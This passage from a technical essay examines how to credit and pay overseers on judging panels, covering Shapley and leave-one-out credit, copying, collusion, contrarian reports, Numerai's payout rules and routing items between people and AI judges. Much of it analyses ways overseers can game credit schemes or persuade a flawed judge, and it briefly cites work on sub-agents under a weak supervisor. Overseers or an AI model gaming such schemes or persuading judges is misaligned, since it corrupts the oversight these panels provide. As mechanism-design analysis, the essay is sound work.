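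An overseer can gain by submitting duplicate marks even when this harms the panel. If C enters a second copy of C's marks in the numerical panel, the squared error rises from 0.589 to 0.613 because the mean now gives C too much weight. With a default error of 4, C's combined Shapley value still rises from 1.079 to 1.372, while A's and B's values each fall from 1.166 to 1.008. Under leave-one-out, each of C's two copies gets −0.024, so C loses by copying.

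Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, studied the general case in which contributions have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing new. Copying never lowers the owner's Shapley total and usually raises it. The owner's Banzhaf total stays the same after the first extra copy and falls after that. For the two people with identical information, the results are:

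| Copies entered by the owner | Shapley: owner, rival | Banzhaf: owner, rival | Leave-one-out: owner, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.500, 0.250 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.375, 0.125 | 0, 0 |

Banzhaf values protect the designer's budget better than they protect the rival, whose pay halves when the owner adds one copy. They make copying unprofitable only because the total payment shrinks, so copying becomes profitable again if the designer scales them to share out a fixed budget. Because all the reports are identical, any rule that treats identical reports alike gives the owner k/(k + 1) of the total payment, a share that grows with each copy.

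Another defence is to reduce credit for reports that resemble others. *A Marketplace for Data* does this with Shapley values, an approach that *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes as heuristic. In an oversight panel, this defence would penalize two overseers for agreeing even if neither had seen the other's marks. A copier could also add a little noise to their report to look independent.

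A company that supplies several raters can also gain credit by registering them under more than one name. Suppose two companies supply two raters each, and any one of the four raters is enough to give the panel its full value. If the designer treats each company as one member, each gets half the credit. If the first company registers its two raters separately, it gets two-thirds. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack and prove that splitting a group of data points raises its expected total credit when each extra point adds less than the one before, by a margin that gradually shrinks.

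They solve this by calculating a Shapley value for each member and adding up the values for each group. In the example, every rater gets a quarter of the credit, so each company gets half however many names it uses. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies their group versions of Shapley's conditions and keeps a group's credit independent of how everyone else divides into groups. However, the rule doesn't prevent copying. If the first company adds a third, redundant rater, its share rises to three-fifths.

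Market scoring rules also remove the gain from splitting a contribution across several names. An overseer who moves a forecast from 0.2 to 0.5 under one name and then to 0.7 under another earns the same total as if they had moved it from 0.2 to 0.7 at once. In Fortnow and Sami's version for people with limited money, splitting a trade never increases the profit either.

Leave-one-out credit makes it unprofitable for raters to submit their own marks twice, but it lets them hurt another rater by copying that rater's marks. If a fourth rater, D, copies C's marks, C's credit falls from 0.361 to −0.024, and D also earns −0.024. A rival company might accept D's small loss to make C look useless.

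The clearest sign of copying is that two overseers make the same unusual mistakes. Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of copying, since careful overseers should often agree. Shared mistakes may also come from a common source, so the designer should check whether they continue when the overseers can't see each other's work.

### Collusion

Two overseers can collude to raise their leave-one-out credits by giving scores that err in opposite directions, so that each is needed to offset the other's error. Suppose A and B both know that an answer deserves a 10. If both give it a 10, removing either one changes nothing, so neither earns anything. If A gives it a 12 and B gives it an 8, their mean is still 10, but removing either one leaves a squared error of 4. Each therefore earns 4, even though their joint judgment is no better than if both had given a 10.

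One sign that two overseers are colluding is that their errors go in opposite directions, since honest overseers' errors are usually positively correlated. Another is that their separate credits add up to more than the panel loses when the designer removes both. For example, if the default error is 4, removing the pair raises the panel's error by 4, while their credits total 8. Specialists who each hold part of a diagnosis can also earn excess credit, so the designer needs to check the errors before accusing anyone.

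The remedy is to subtract something the colluders can't change, such as a fixed sum or the average score of other panels. A and B can then gain only by improving their own panel's score. The reward is again Groves's fixed sum plus a share of the total, so it no longer measures precisely what each overseer adds.

Arnold and colleagues' experiment suggests that the sacrifice can be worthwhile. They compared profit sharing with a Groves payment that depended on a manager's own actual profit and the other manager's reported profit, so each could earn more if the other exaggerated. In theory, both should still have reported honestly, because that earned each the most whatever the other reported. But when they could exchange anonymous messages, average misreporting more than tripled and stayed high until the end of the ten rounds. Random audits reduced it to slightly above the level without messages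 but didn't end the collusion. Headquarters earned more under profit sharing, with or without messages, than under any version of the Groves payment.

### Contrarian reports

An overseer with nothing to add may also disagree to stand out. Suppose nine overseers average 0.2 and the tenth privately agrees with them but reports 1.0. The tenth gains 0.122 in credit if the event happens and loses 0.038 if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of the event, the expected credit is −0.006, so disagreeing without evidence loses credit on average.

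That changes if the designer replaces each negative payment with zero. The contrarian then expects to earn 0.024 per item, while an honest report of 0.2 always earns nothing. Overseers need to be able to lose something, as forecasters do at Numerai, which makes them stake their own money. Averaging credit over many items before setting a minimum of zero also reduces the problem, because losses then offset gains.

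The designer can detect contrarians by checking how often overseers are right when they disagree with the panel. If the panel gives a set of items a 20% probability, and an overseer who keeps saying 100% is right on about 20% of them, that overseer has added no information.

### Withheld effort

Contribution pay can also make careful work seem pointless. If one overseer's independent error variance falls by 1, the error variance of a mean of n marks falls by 1/n². In a panel of ten, the overseer's extra work lowers it by only 0.01. Pay for personal accuracy would reward the full improvement. Groves assumes that any gain is enough to motivate people, as he says economic theory usually does. He acknowledges in a footnote that a larger share might reasonably be expected to motivate them more.

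Redundant overseers have a further reason to do less. Suppose A and B each count the effort of judging an answer as a loss of 0.05, which is more than the 0.036 that either can earn when both work. If A skips the item, B's credit rises to 0.875, so B should do the work. The panel also benefits, because it saves 0.05 in effort and loses only 0.036. But if A and B each assume that the other will judge the item, both skip it and the panel loses 0.911.

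The designer can repeat items to find overseers who are guessing. Low credit isn't enough to identify them, because a diligent overseer whose judgments duplicate someone else's may also earn almost nothing. To detect skipped work, the designer can check whether similar overseers keep leaving the same items to each other.

### Accuracy pay and conformity

Paying overseers for their own accuracy avoids some of these problems. If a proper scoring rule is applied to each overseer's own report, nobody gains by exaggerating, and one overseer's mistake doesn't raise another's pay. The main fault of this scheme is that it rewards overseers for adopting one another's opinions.

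Suppose C can see A's and B's marks before giving one. The error variance is 1.5 for C's own estimate and 0.950 for the mean of A's and B's marks. C's most accurate mark puts 39% weight on C's own estimate and 61% on that mean, which reduces C's error variance to 0.582. Accuracy pay rewards C well for this, but A's and B's shared error is now in all three marks, and the squared error of the panel's simple mean rises from 0.589 to 0.745. C's leave-one-out credit falls from 0.361 to 0.205, so contribution pay would discourage the blending.

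*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 141 people in 23 groups. Participants marked where they thought places were on a map of London, then answered again, on some trials after seeing the mean of the group's first answers. A participant earned an entry in a prize draw for a correct answer of their own on some trials and for a correct group mean on others.

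When people were rewarded for their own answers, seeing the mean led them to move their answers towards it and made the group less accurate. The researchers put the probability of each effect above 99%. When the reward depended on the group's answer, the probabilities were 73% that seeing the mean reduced diversity and 69% that it increased error, which is weak evidence for either effect. This fits the example of C, although strong evidence under one reward and weak evidence under the other doesn't establish that the effects differed. The group reward wasn't leave-one-out pay, but in theory it gives people the same reasons to choose one answer over another.

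In *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups* (Deffner, Mezey and colleagues, 2024), 160 people searched a virtual landscape for coins in groups of four. Some kept what they found, while others were paid according to their group's total. When the coins lay in a few rich patches, people who kept their own coins were more likely to head for a patch that someone else had discovered. They collected about eight fewer coins per round than when the coins were spread out, while people paid by the group's total did about equally well in both landscapes. Finding coins is different from judging answers, but in both cases copying can benefit an individual while leaving the group with less to draw on.

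Conformity can make a panel's joint judgment much less accurate. Suppose 100 forecasters have all read the same public report, and each has private evidence. The public report and each piece of private evidence have independent errors with variance 1. If pay depends on personal accuracy, each forecaster gives the two sources equal weight, which halves their own error variance. The private errors nearly cancel in the panel's mean, but half of the public error remains, so the mean has an error variance of 0.2525. That variance would be 0.01 if everyone ignored the public report. Contribution pay would encourage forecasters to give the public report only about 1% of the weight, since the panel needs to count it only once.

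Competition might have a similar effect. Bazazi and colleagues cite theoretical work by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer on contests that give prizes to the most accurate forecasters. Competitors can't get ahead by repeating what everyone knows, so they give public information less weight, which improves the crowd's forecast. But a contest can also tempt people with no private evidence to gamble on an unusual answer.

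The simplest protection is to collect each overseer's judgment before they see anyone else's, though this also prevents overseers from learning from one another. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that seeing other people's answers can make a crowd's guesses worse, but also that social learning can help groups beat their best individual members.

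### Rewarding correct minorities

*Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) proposes paying people only when they are right and most others are wrong. In its model, many independent factors of differing importance determine a yes-or-no outcome. Each person observes one factor and votes accordingly, and the majority vote is the group's prediction. People gradually switch to observing factors that earn others more.

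Mann and Helbing compared three rewards:

- **Binary:** everyone who is right gets the same amount.
- **Market:** everyone who is right gets an equal share of a fixed sum.
- **Minority:** people who are right get a reward only if fewer than half of the others are right.

With 10,000 factors, binary rewards led almost everyone to watch the single most important one. Under market rewards, people watched only the top 10% of factors, and the group's accuracy was about 65%, compared with about 80% when people were spread evenly over all the factors. Minority rewards brought accuracy to nearly 100%, because the number of people watching each factor became proportional to its importance.

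The model explains why rewards for accuracy can leave useful evidence unexamined, but its minority reward would be easy to exploit in practice. On a yes-or-no question, someone who can predict the majority's verdict and always votes the other way is right whenever the majority is wrong, and so collects every available reward without reading the answers. The model assumes that people vote according to what they observe, which rules this strategy out.

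Minority rewards also pay out only when the panel is wrong, so they become rare as the panel approaches perfect accuracy. Mann and Helbing offset this in their simulations by rescaling the rewards to keep the average constant, but a designer who did the same would have to pay very large sums on the few occasions when the panel erred. An overseer would also gain from misleading colleagues and then voting correctly.

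Leave-one-out credit under majority voting instead rewards a vote that makes the panel right when it would otherwise have been wrong or tied. It penalizes overseers who automatically disagree when their votes turn right verdicts into wrong ones. But in a large panel, one vote almost never decides the result, so leave-one-out credit gives overseers much less guidance about which evidence the panel is neglecting.

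### Contributing to a flawed judge's score

All of these comparisons assume that the value function measures the right thing. If the designer has no reference labels and uses a judge's approval as the score, an overseer's contribution is whatever they add to that approval, so they earn as much by persuading the judge as by improving the work.

Leave-one-out credit, which is the judge's score with an overseer minus the score without them, removes only biases that the overseer cannot influence. If the judge gives every answer one point too many, the extra point appears in both scores and cancels. But if the judge gives an extra point for a confident tone, an overseer who makes the answer sound more confident earns that point even if the answer is no better.

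Park's 2026 Stanford student project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, found that counterfactual credit left a smaller gap between a weak grader's reward and true quality than other ways of dividing the reward. The formula can't guarantee this. If a critic's comments raise the judge's score only by sounding convincing, removing them lowers the score, so the critic appears to have made a real contribution.

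To detect persuasion, the designer can calculate each overseer's credit twice on a small set of items, once with the judge's scores and once with reference labels that the judge didn't help produce. A critic who gets 10 points of credit with the judge's scores but none with the labels has changed the judge's scores without making them more accurate.

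## Choosing and running a payment scheme

For years, Numerai, a hedge fund, has paid outsiders for what they add to a joint forecast, and it has rewritten the payment formula several times. Participants use data from the fund to predict how stocks will perform, and the fund trades on a combination of their predictions. Numerai reported managing about $700 million in 2026.

Participants can stake NMR, the fund's own digital token, on their predictions. Under the rules in Numerai's *Staking*, a good score earns more tokens and a bad score destroys part of the stake. The fund's combined model, the Meta Model, is an average of the predictions weighted by stake. People can also submit predictions without a stake, and these get scores but have no weight in the combined model. The fund reasons that anyone can be right by luck, but people who risk their own tokens are probably making a genuine attempt.

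### Scores for accuracy and contribution

The accuracy score, CORR, is the correlation between a participant's predictions and the target, which measures how the stocks later performed. According to Numerai's *Definitions*, the calculation gives extra weight to extreme predictions.

The contribution score is Meta Model Contribution, or MMC. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the steps:

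1. Rank the participant's predictions and the combined model's, and rescale each set to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the results p and m.
2. Subtract from p the part that m already contains, which is m times the correlation ρ between them.
3. Take the covariance of the remainder with the target y.

MMC = cov(y, p − ρ × m) = cov(y, p) − ρ × cov(y, m).

The fund's founder, Richard Craib, asked how much the combined model's correlation with the target would change if one participant's stake rose slightly. Numerai explains that this formula gives the answer. A small extra weight ε on p raises the combination's covariance with the target by ε × cov(y, p) and its standard deviation from 1 to about 1 + ερ. Dividing the new covariance by the new standard deviation gives a change of ε × MMC, apart from a constant, so MMC is a form of influence.

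CORR and MMC rank the three numerical raters differently. If the marks that the answers deserve have a variance of 2, CORR is 0.82 for A and B and 0.76 for C (ignoring the extra weight on extreme predictions). With the target rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, MMC is −0.014 for A and B and +0.026 for C, the same signs as their influence. Participants' MMC scores, multiplied by their stakes, add up to roughly zero, as influences do, so paying on MMC alone would take about as much from some participants as it gave to others.

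### True Contribution

The fund uses an optimizer to turn the combined model into a portfolio while limiting various risks, so a prediction can correlate well with the target and still barely affect what the fund buys. True Contribution was an attempt to pay for a prediction's effect on the portfolio's returns.

Numerai first tried leave-one-out credit, rebuilding the portfolio without each participant in turn. Under this method, identical predictions got different scores if their stakes differed, and unstaked predictions always scored zero. The fund switched to a gradient, which it could calculate for everyone from a single portfolio. Numerai's *True Contribution (TC)* defines the score as the gradient of the optimized portfolio's return with respect to a stake, or how fast the return changes as the stake grows.

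One participant objected that the best model would score zero if its stake were exactly right, because influence is always zero at the best weights. The model's owner would then have a reason to withdraw a stake that the fund needed.

Numerai's calculation partly addresses the objection. It set a random half of the stakes to zero, calculated the gradients, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. A participant's own stake was therefore missing about half the time, and when it is missing, a useful model gets a positive score. At the best weights for A, B and C, averaging the gradients over the seven non-empty panels that random omission can leave gives 1.40 for A and B and 2.17 for C, instead of zero. The correction should be weaker in a large crowd, where a random half of the forecasts has nearly the same average as the whole.

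According to Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, True Contribution was also a black box that depended on the optimizer's settings and even on the size of the funds. Participants could choose which scores to stake on, and many large stakers chose CORR alone and earned money while making the portfolio worse. Stakes returned 30.65% on average over a year in which the fund did poorly.

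The fund's first plan was to pay on MMC alone. Several participants wanted to keep CORR, and one warned that without it people would keep changing their models to chase whatever the combined model currently lacked. The formula that took effect on 2 January 2024 included both:

payout rate = 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC.

Numerai said it returned to MMC because MMC was more stable than True Contribution, participants could calculate it themselves, and the fund's own performance had been steadiest when it paid on MMC. The steadier performance is weak evidence for MMC, because the fund had also changed its targets since then.

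Accuracy and contribution have nearly equal weight, even though the multiplier for contribution is four times as large, because the two scores are in different units. CORR, the accuracy score, is a correlation. MMC, the contribution score, is a covariance with a target that takes five values between 0 and 1 and has a standard deviation of about 0.22. When both scores are put on the scale of a correlation, the weights are 0.5 for CORR and 0.45 for MMC.

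### The rules since 2024

| Rounds starting from | Payout rate | Period scored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC | 20 trading days |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC | 20 trading days |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC | 60 trading days |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC | 60 trading days |

Numerai announced both the January change (Numerai, 2026) and the August one. Multipliers have been much larger since August, but participants' risk has not risen in proportion, because each of 64 overlapping rounds now has its own share of a participant's stake. Previously, the whole stake backed every overlapping round at once.

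Numerai's *Scoring* defines the newest scores, NCORR and NMMC, which measure accuracy and contribution after removing the part of a prediction that follows certain known factors. The fund also planned to penalize predictions that change a lot between rounds, starting on 14 November. A participant would keep the whole payout if the average change was 0.1 or less, but only 54% of it at 0.2.

The November rules cap gains at 200% of a round's stake and losses at 100%. Unequal caps can reward people just for taking risks. For example, someone whose uncapped result is equally likely to be +150% or −150% would gain 25% of the stake on average, because the cap limits the loss to 100%.

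Numerai also returned to using gradients of portfolio performance in September 2025, when the fund's sister tournament, Signals, began basing part of its payments on one, as its *Signals Alpha, MPC, and Turnover* describes. A year later, Numerai (2026) replaced that formula with neutral correlation and neutral contribution in Signals too.

### What carries over to oversight

An oversight panel can pay everyone on the same fixed mix of accuracy and contribution, as Numerai does, so that nobody can opt out of the contribution part. It can also use a formula that overseers can check themselves, and let newcomers build a record before their judgments count.

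The multipliers used for stock predictions would need to change for raters. With multipliers of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.45 for contribution, A would earn 0.40 and C only 0.39, even though C contributes far more. Correlations with stock returns are usually tiny, so a small contribution makes a large difference to pay, but raters' marks correlate strongly with the reference labels, so their pay depends mostly on accuracy. To pay C 50% more than A, the designer would have to raise the multiplier for contribution from 0.45 to about 5.

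Numerai also learns the outcome of every prediction. The first scores arrive within days of a round closing. The final score took about a month under the 20-day target and takes about 12 weeks under the 60-day one. An oversight panel, by contrast, may get reference labels for only a small sample of its work, and those labels may contain the same errors as the panel's judgments.

Stakes are even harder to copy. Most raters can't reasonably put their own money at risk, and an AI judge has none. Stakes give weight to wealth as well as skill. One participant calculated that Numerai's 50 largest stakes accounted for 63.3% of the combined model, and that 33 of them, accounting for 48.7%, had performed below average over the previous year. A designer would do better to base weights on overseers' past performance.

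Numerai has a milder way of handling losses that suits salaried raters. Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* explains that if a participant keeps staking on the same model, losses can accumulate and later gains can offset them. A designer could likewise add up ten months of positive and negative credits before paying a bonus. The rater in the earlier example, who contributes nothing, would then earn 0.08 points a month by luck instead of 0.25. The designer would need to stop raters from escaping a negative balance by rejoining under another name.

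### Matching the rule to its use

Numerai uses stakes for weighting and scores for payment, so the two can change separately. A designer should separate four uses of credit:

| Use | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Paying overseers | Leave-one-out credit as a bonus; Shapley values if a fixed budget must be divided |
| Weighting their judgments | Influence, or past contributions, tested on later items |
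| Selecting a panel | The scores of whole candidate panels |
| Training an AI overseer | The whole panel's score, compared across several attempts at the same item |

Different decisions about a rater require different measures. With equal weights, Rater A's influence is −0.030, A's leave-one-out credit is +0.036, and A's Shapley value is 1.166 when the default error is 4. Based on the influence, the designer should give A slightly less weight. Based on the leave-one-out credit, the designer should keep A on the panel if A costs little. Based on the Shapley value, A should receive a substantial share if the raters are dividing the panel's whole value.

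To choose overseers, the designer can start with the most accurate one and keep adding whoever improves the joint score most. With the numerical raters, the designer would pick A, then C, then B, and the squared error would fall from 1.000 to 0.625 to 0.589. If each additional rater costs as much as a 0.05 reduction in error is worth, the designer should stop at A and C, because adding B reduces the error by only 0.036. This method can miss specialists who are useful only together, so the designer should also try adding likely pairs.

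Training an AI overseer doesn't require its exact credit as long as the other overseers stay fixed, because every attempt at an item then has the same baseline. The designer may still want to start by rewarding the overseer's own accuracy, because that reward is less noisy.

### A fee, an accuracy floor and a bonus

Human raters need a payment that covers their time. Suppose each of the three numerical raters gets a fixed fee of $100 if their own mean squared error is at most 2, plus a bonus of $200 per unit of leave-one-out credit. A and B each earn $107, and C earns $172. With the bonus alone, A and B would earn only $7 each and would probably leave.

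The fixed fee pays for careful work that duplicates someone else's. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation methods, recommends hourly rates based on how long the work takes, because a flat rate per task rewards speed and leaves careful workers with low hourly pay. It also reports that bonuses can improve accuracy, depending on how hard the task is and how clear the criteria are.

The floor keeps people from earning a bonus with bad judgments that happen to help the average. When the colluders mark an answer 12 and 8 and it deserves a 10, each has a squared error of 4, so both would fail. The floor should be pass or fail, because pay that rose with accuracy would reward C for copying A and B. C already passes comfortably, so copying them gains C nothing under a pass-or-fail floor. Specialists need a floor that covers only questions in their own field.

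*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a captioning project with a similar mixture. Annotators get base pay, plus a $5 bonus if every task in a set reaches 90% accuracy. Reviewers, who correct the annotators' work, earn from $15 for a set that needs little correction up to $35 for a very inaccurate one.

That gives reviewers a reason to report mistakes that aren't there. The project penalizes reviewers for wrong corrections, audits their work at random and lets people request a regrade. Driving out a redundant but competent annotator can also be expensive. The project's new annotators usually need 1.5 to 3 months of paid training, which is its largest single cost.

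### Measuring contribution by random omission

If overseers work separately, the designer can calculate the bonus from their stored judgments. If they talk to one another, the designer can instead leave each of them out of a random share of items and compare the results:

credit = panel's average score with the overseer − panel's average score without them.

Randomly omitting an overseer from some items measures everything the overseer does, including asking a question that leads someone else to the answer. In the earlier example, C warned A and B about a misleading source and lost credit for it. Random omission would reward C for the warning, provided that A and B hadn't already learned to avoid the source when they judged the items without C.

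The designer should randomly choose which items each overseer will skip before anyone sees the items, since overseers who choose for themselves may skip the hard ones. If only one overseer is absent at a time, the scheme estimates leave-one-out credit. If several are absent at once, the estimate also averages over smaller panels, which gives redundant members more credit.

Random omission needs many labels because it compares the panel's accuracy with and without an overseer on different items. Suppose a panel is about 80% accurate and has 10,000 labelled items. If the designer omits an overseer from 10% of them, the overseer's estimated credit has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Omitting the overseer from half the items reduces the standard error to 0.8 points, but if the overseer adds 3 points to the panel's accuracy, average accuracy falls by 1.5 points instead of 0.3.

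Numerai's version of random omission was only a calculation on stored predictions. Repeating it with new random draws gave scores that were 99.5% correlated, which shows that 100 draws were enough to make the calculation stable. But every repetition used the same stock returns, so the correlation doesn't show that a participant's score would be similar in the next round.

### Checks before the first payment

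The designer should first run the scheme without paying anyone on it and see whether the credits are stable. One check is to divide the labelled items randomly into halves, calculate everyone's credit on each half, and correlate the two sets of credits. If the correlation is r, the share of the variation in full-sample credits that reflects real differences is about

2r / (1 + r).

A correlation of 0.17 gives 29%, the same as the shrinkage factor in the earlier example with 1,000 items. Bonuses based on those credits would mostly reward luck. Splitting the items by date instead shows whether the overseers who contribute this month are likely to contribute next month too.

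Next, the designer can enter one overseer's judgments twice and recalculate. That overseer's total pay should not rise, and nobody else's should fall sharply. Shapley values fail the first test, and leave-one-out credit fails the second because copying C's marks reduces C's credit to zero. A scheme that uses leave-one-out credit must therefore find copies before it calculates pay. The designer can also add a slightly noisy copy to check whether the scheme detects it.

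Credits that come from influence or from an AI judge's estimate also need to be checked against what happens when overseers are actually removed. The designer can remove a few overseers with high, medium and low credits, rerun the panel or retrain the reward model, and compare the change in score with the predicted change. If the credits rank overseers correctly but their sizes are wrong, the designer can use them to choose which labels to recheck, but not to decide how much to pay.

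As a last check, the designer can recalculate the credits for a different panel, such as one with a newer AI judge or without a rater who may leave. If B leaves, for instance, A's credit rises from 0.036 to 0.875. If credits change this much, the designer should recalculate them whenever the panel changes and avoid promising anyone a long-term rate.

Raters' accuracy also changes over time. When Jain and colleagues ran a third round of tests with the same pool of raters at Google DeepMind, unassisted individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Combining the raters' votes with the AI's ratings gave 90.3% accuracy, up from 89.3% in the first round. A credit from the first round would have understated what the raters added by the third.

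### Sending items to the people who add most

A designer can often gain more by changing who judges which items than by adjusting the bonus. Jain and colleagues had their AI rater judge each sentence 50 times and used the share of valid verdicts that agreed with the majority as its confidence. To use this method, a designer has people and the AI judge the same labelled sample, compares their accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence, and sends people the items at the levels where they are more accurate. The designer should choose the confidence cut-off on one set of items and test it on another.

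At Google DeepMind, this rule sent only 15% of the sentences to people. If each sentence gets 5.5 ratings at $1 each, the 10.8-point gain in accuracy on those sentences costs about $51 per additional correct verdict. Sending every sentence to people would cost nearly seven times as much in total and reduce overall accuracy.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of using the AI to help raters. Only one significantly improved individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong.

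With evidence from the AI, a majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%. On the same assumptions, each additional correct verdict would cost about $23. Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from practice, since the assisted votes came later and people from earlier rounds could take part. By the third round, evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than they were unaided.

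Low confidence doesn't always mean that people will do better. Xu and colleagues picked out the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, from tests of knowledge, reasoning and detecting deception. On these, people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Sending them to people would have lost nine points. The designer should instead estimate, for each type of item,

gain from using people = share that only the people get right − share that only the AI gets right.

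Across all the items in the study by Shi and colleagues, the difference for people against Anthropic's Sonnet is 12.7% − 15.5% = −2.8 points. But it varied by subject. People caught a relatively large share of the AI's mistakes on questions about deceptive behaviour, while the AI was often right when people were wrong on bias and fairness. Subject is therefore a reasonable starting point for deciding where to send items, but the designer still has to test a subject-based rule on new items, because the study's confidence-based rules didn't help on average.

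The same study gives another reason for caution about assisting people who are there to catch the AI's mistakes. Sonnet offered raters up to three answers in random order. When its top answer was wrong but another option was right, raters who picked one of the options chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. Raters' accuracy at recognizing unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7% unaided to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% when Gemini divided up the task. A designer can limit this by collecting an unaided judgment before showing any help.

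Whatever the routing rule, the designer should send a random share of all items, perhaps 5%, to both the people and the AI. Otherwise nobody will notice if the AI becomes confidently wrong or the people get better at the kinds of items they no longer see.

Routing also affects pay, because the people who add most get the hardest items. At Google DeepMind, the human majority vote was 80.6% accurate on all the sentences but 71.3% on those the routing rule sent to people. A minimum accuracy of 75% would have penalized the raters for judging the sentences where the panel needed them. The designer should set the minimum using items of the same difficulty, or calculate it from the random 5%.
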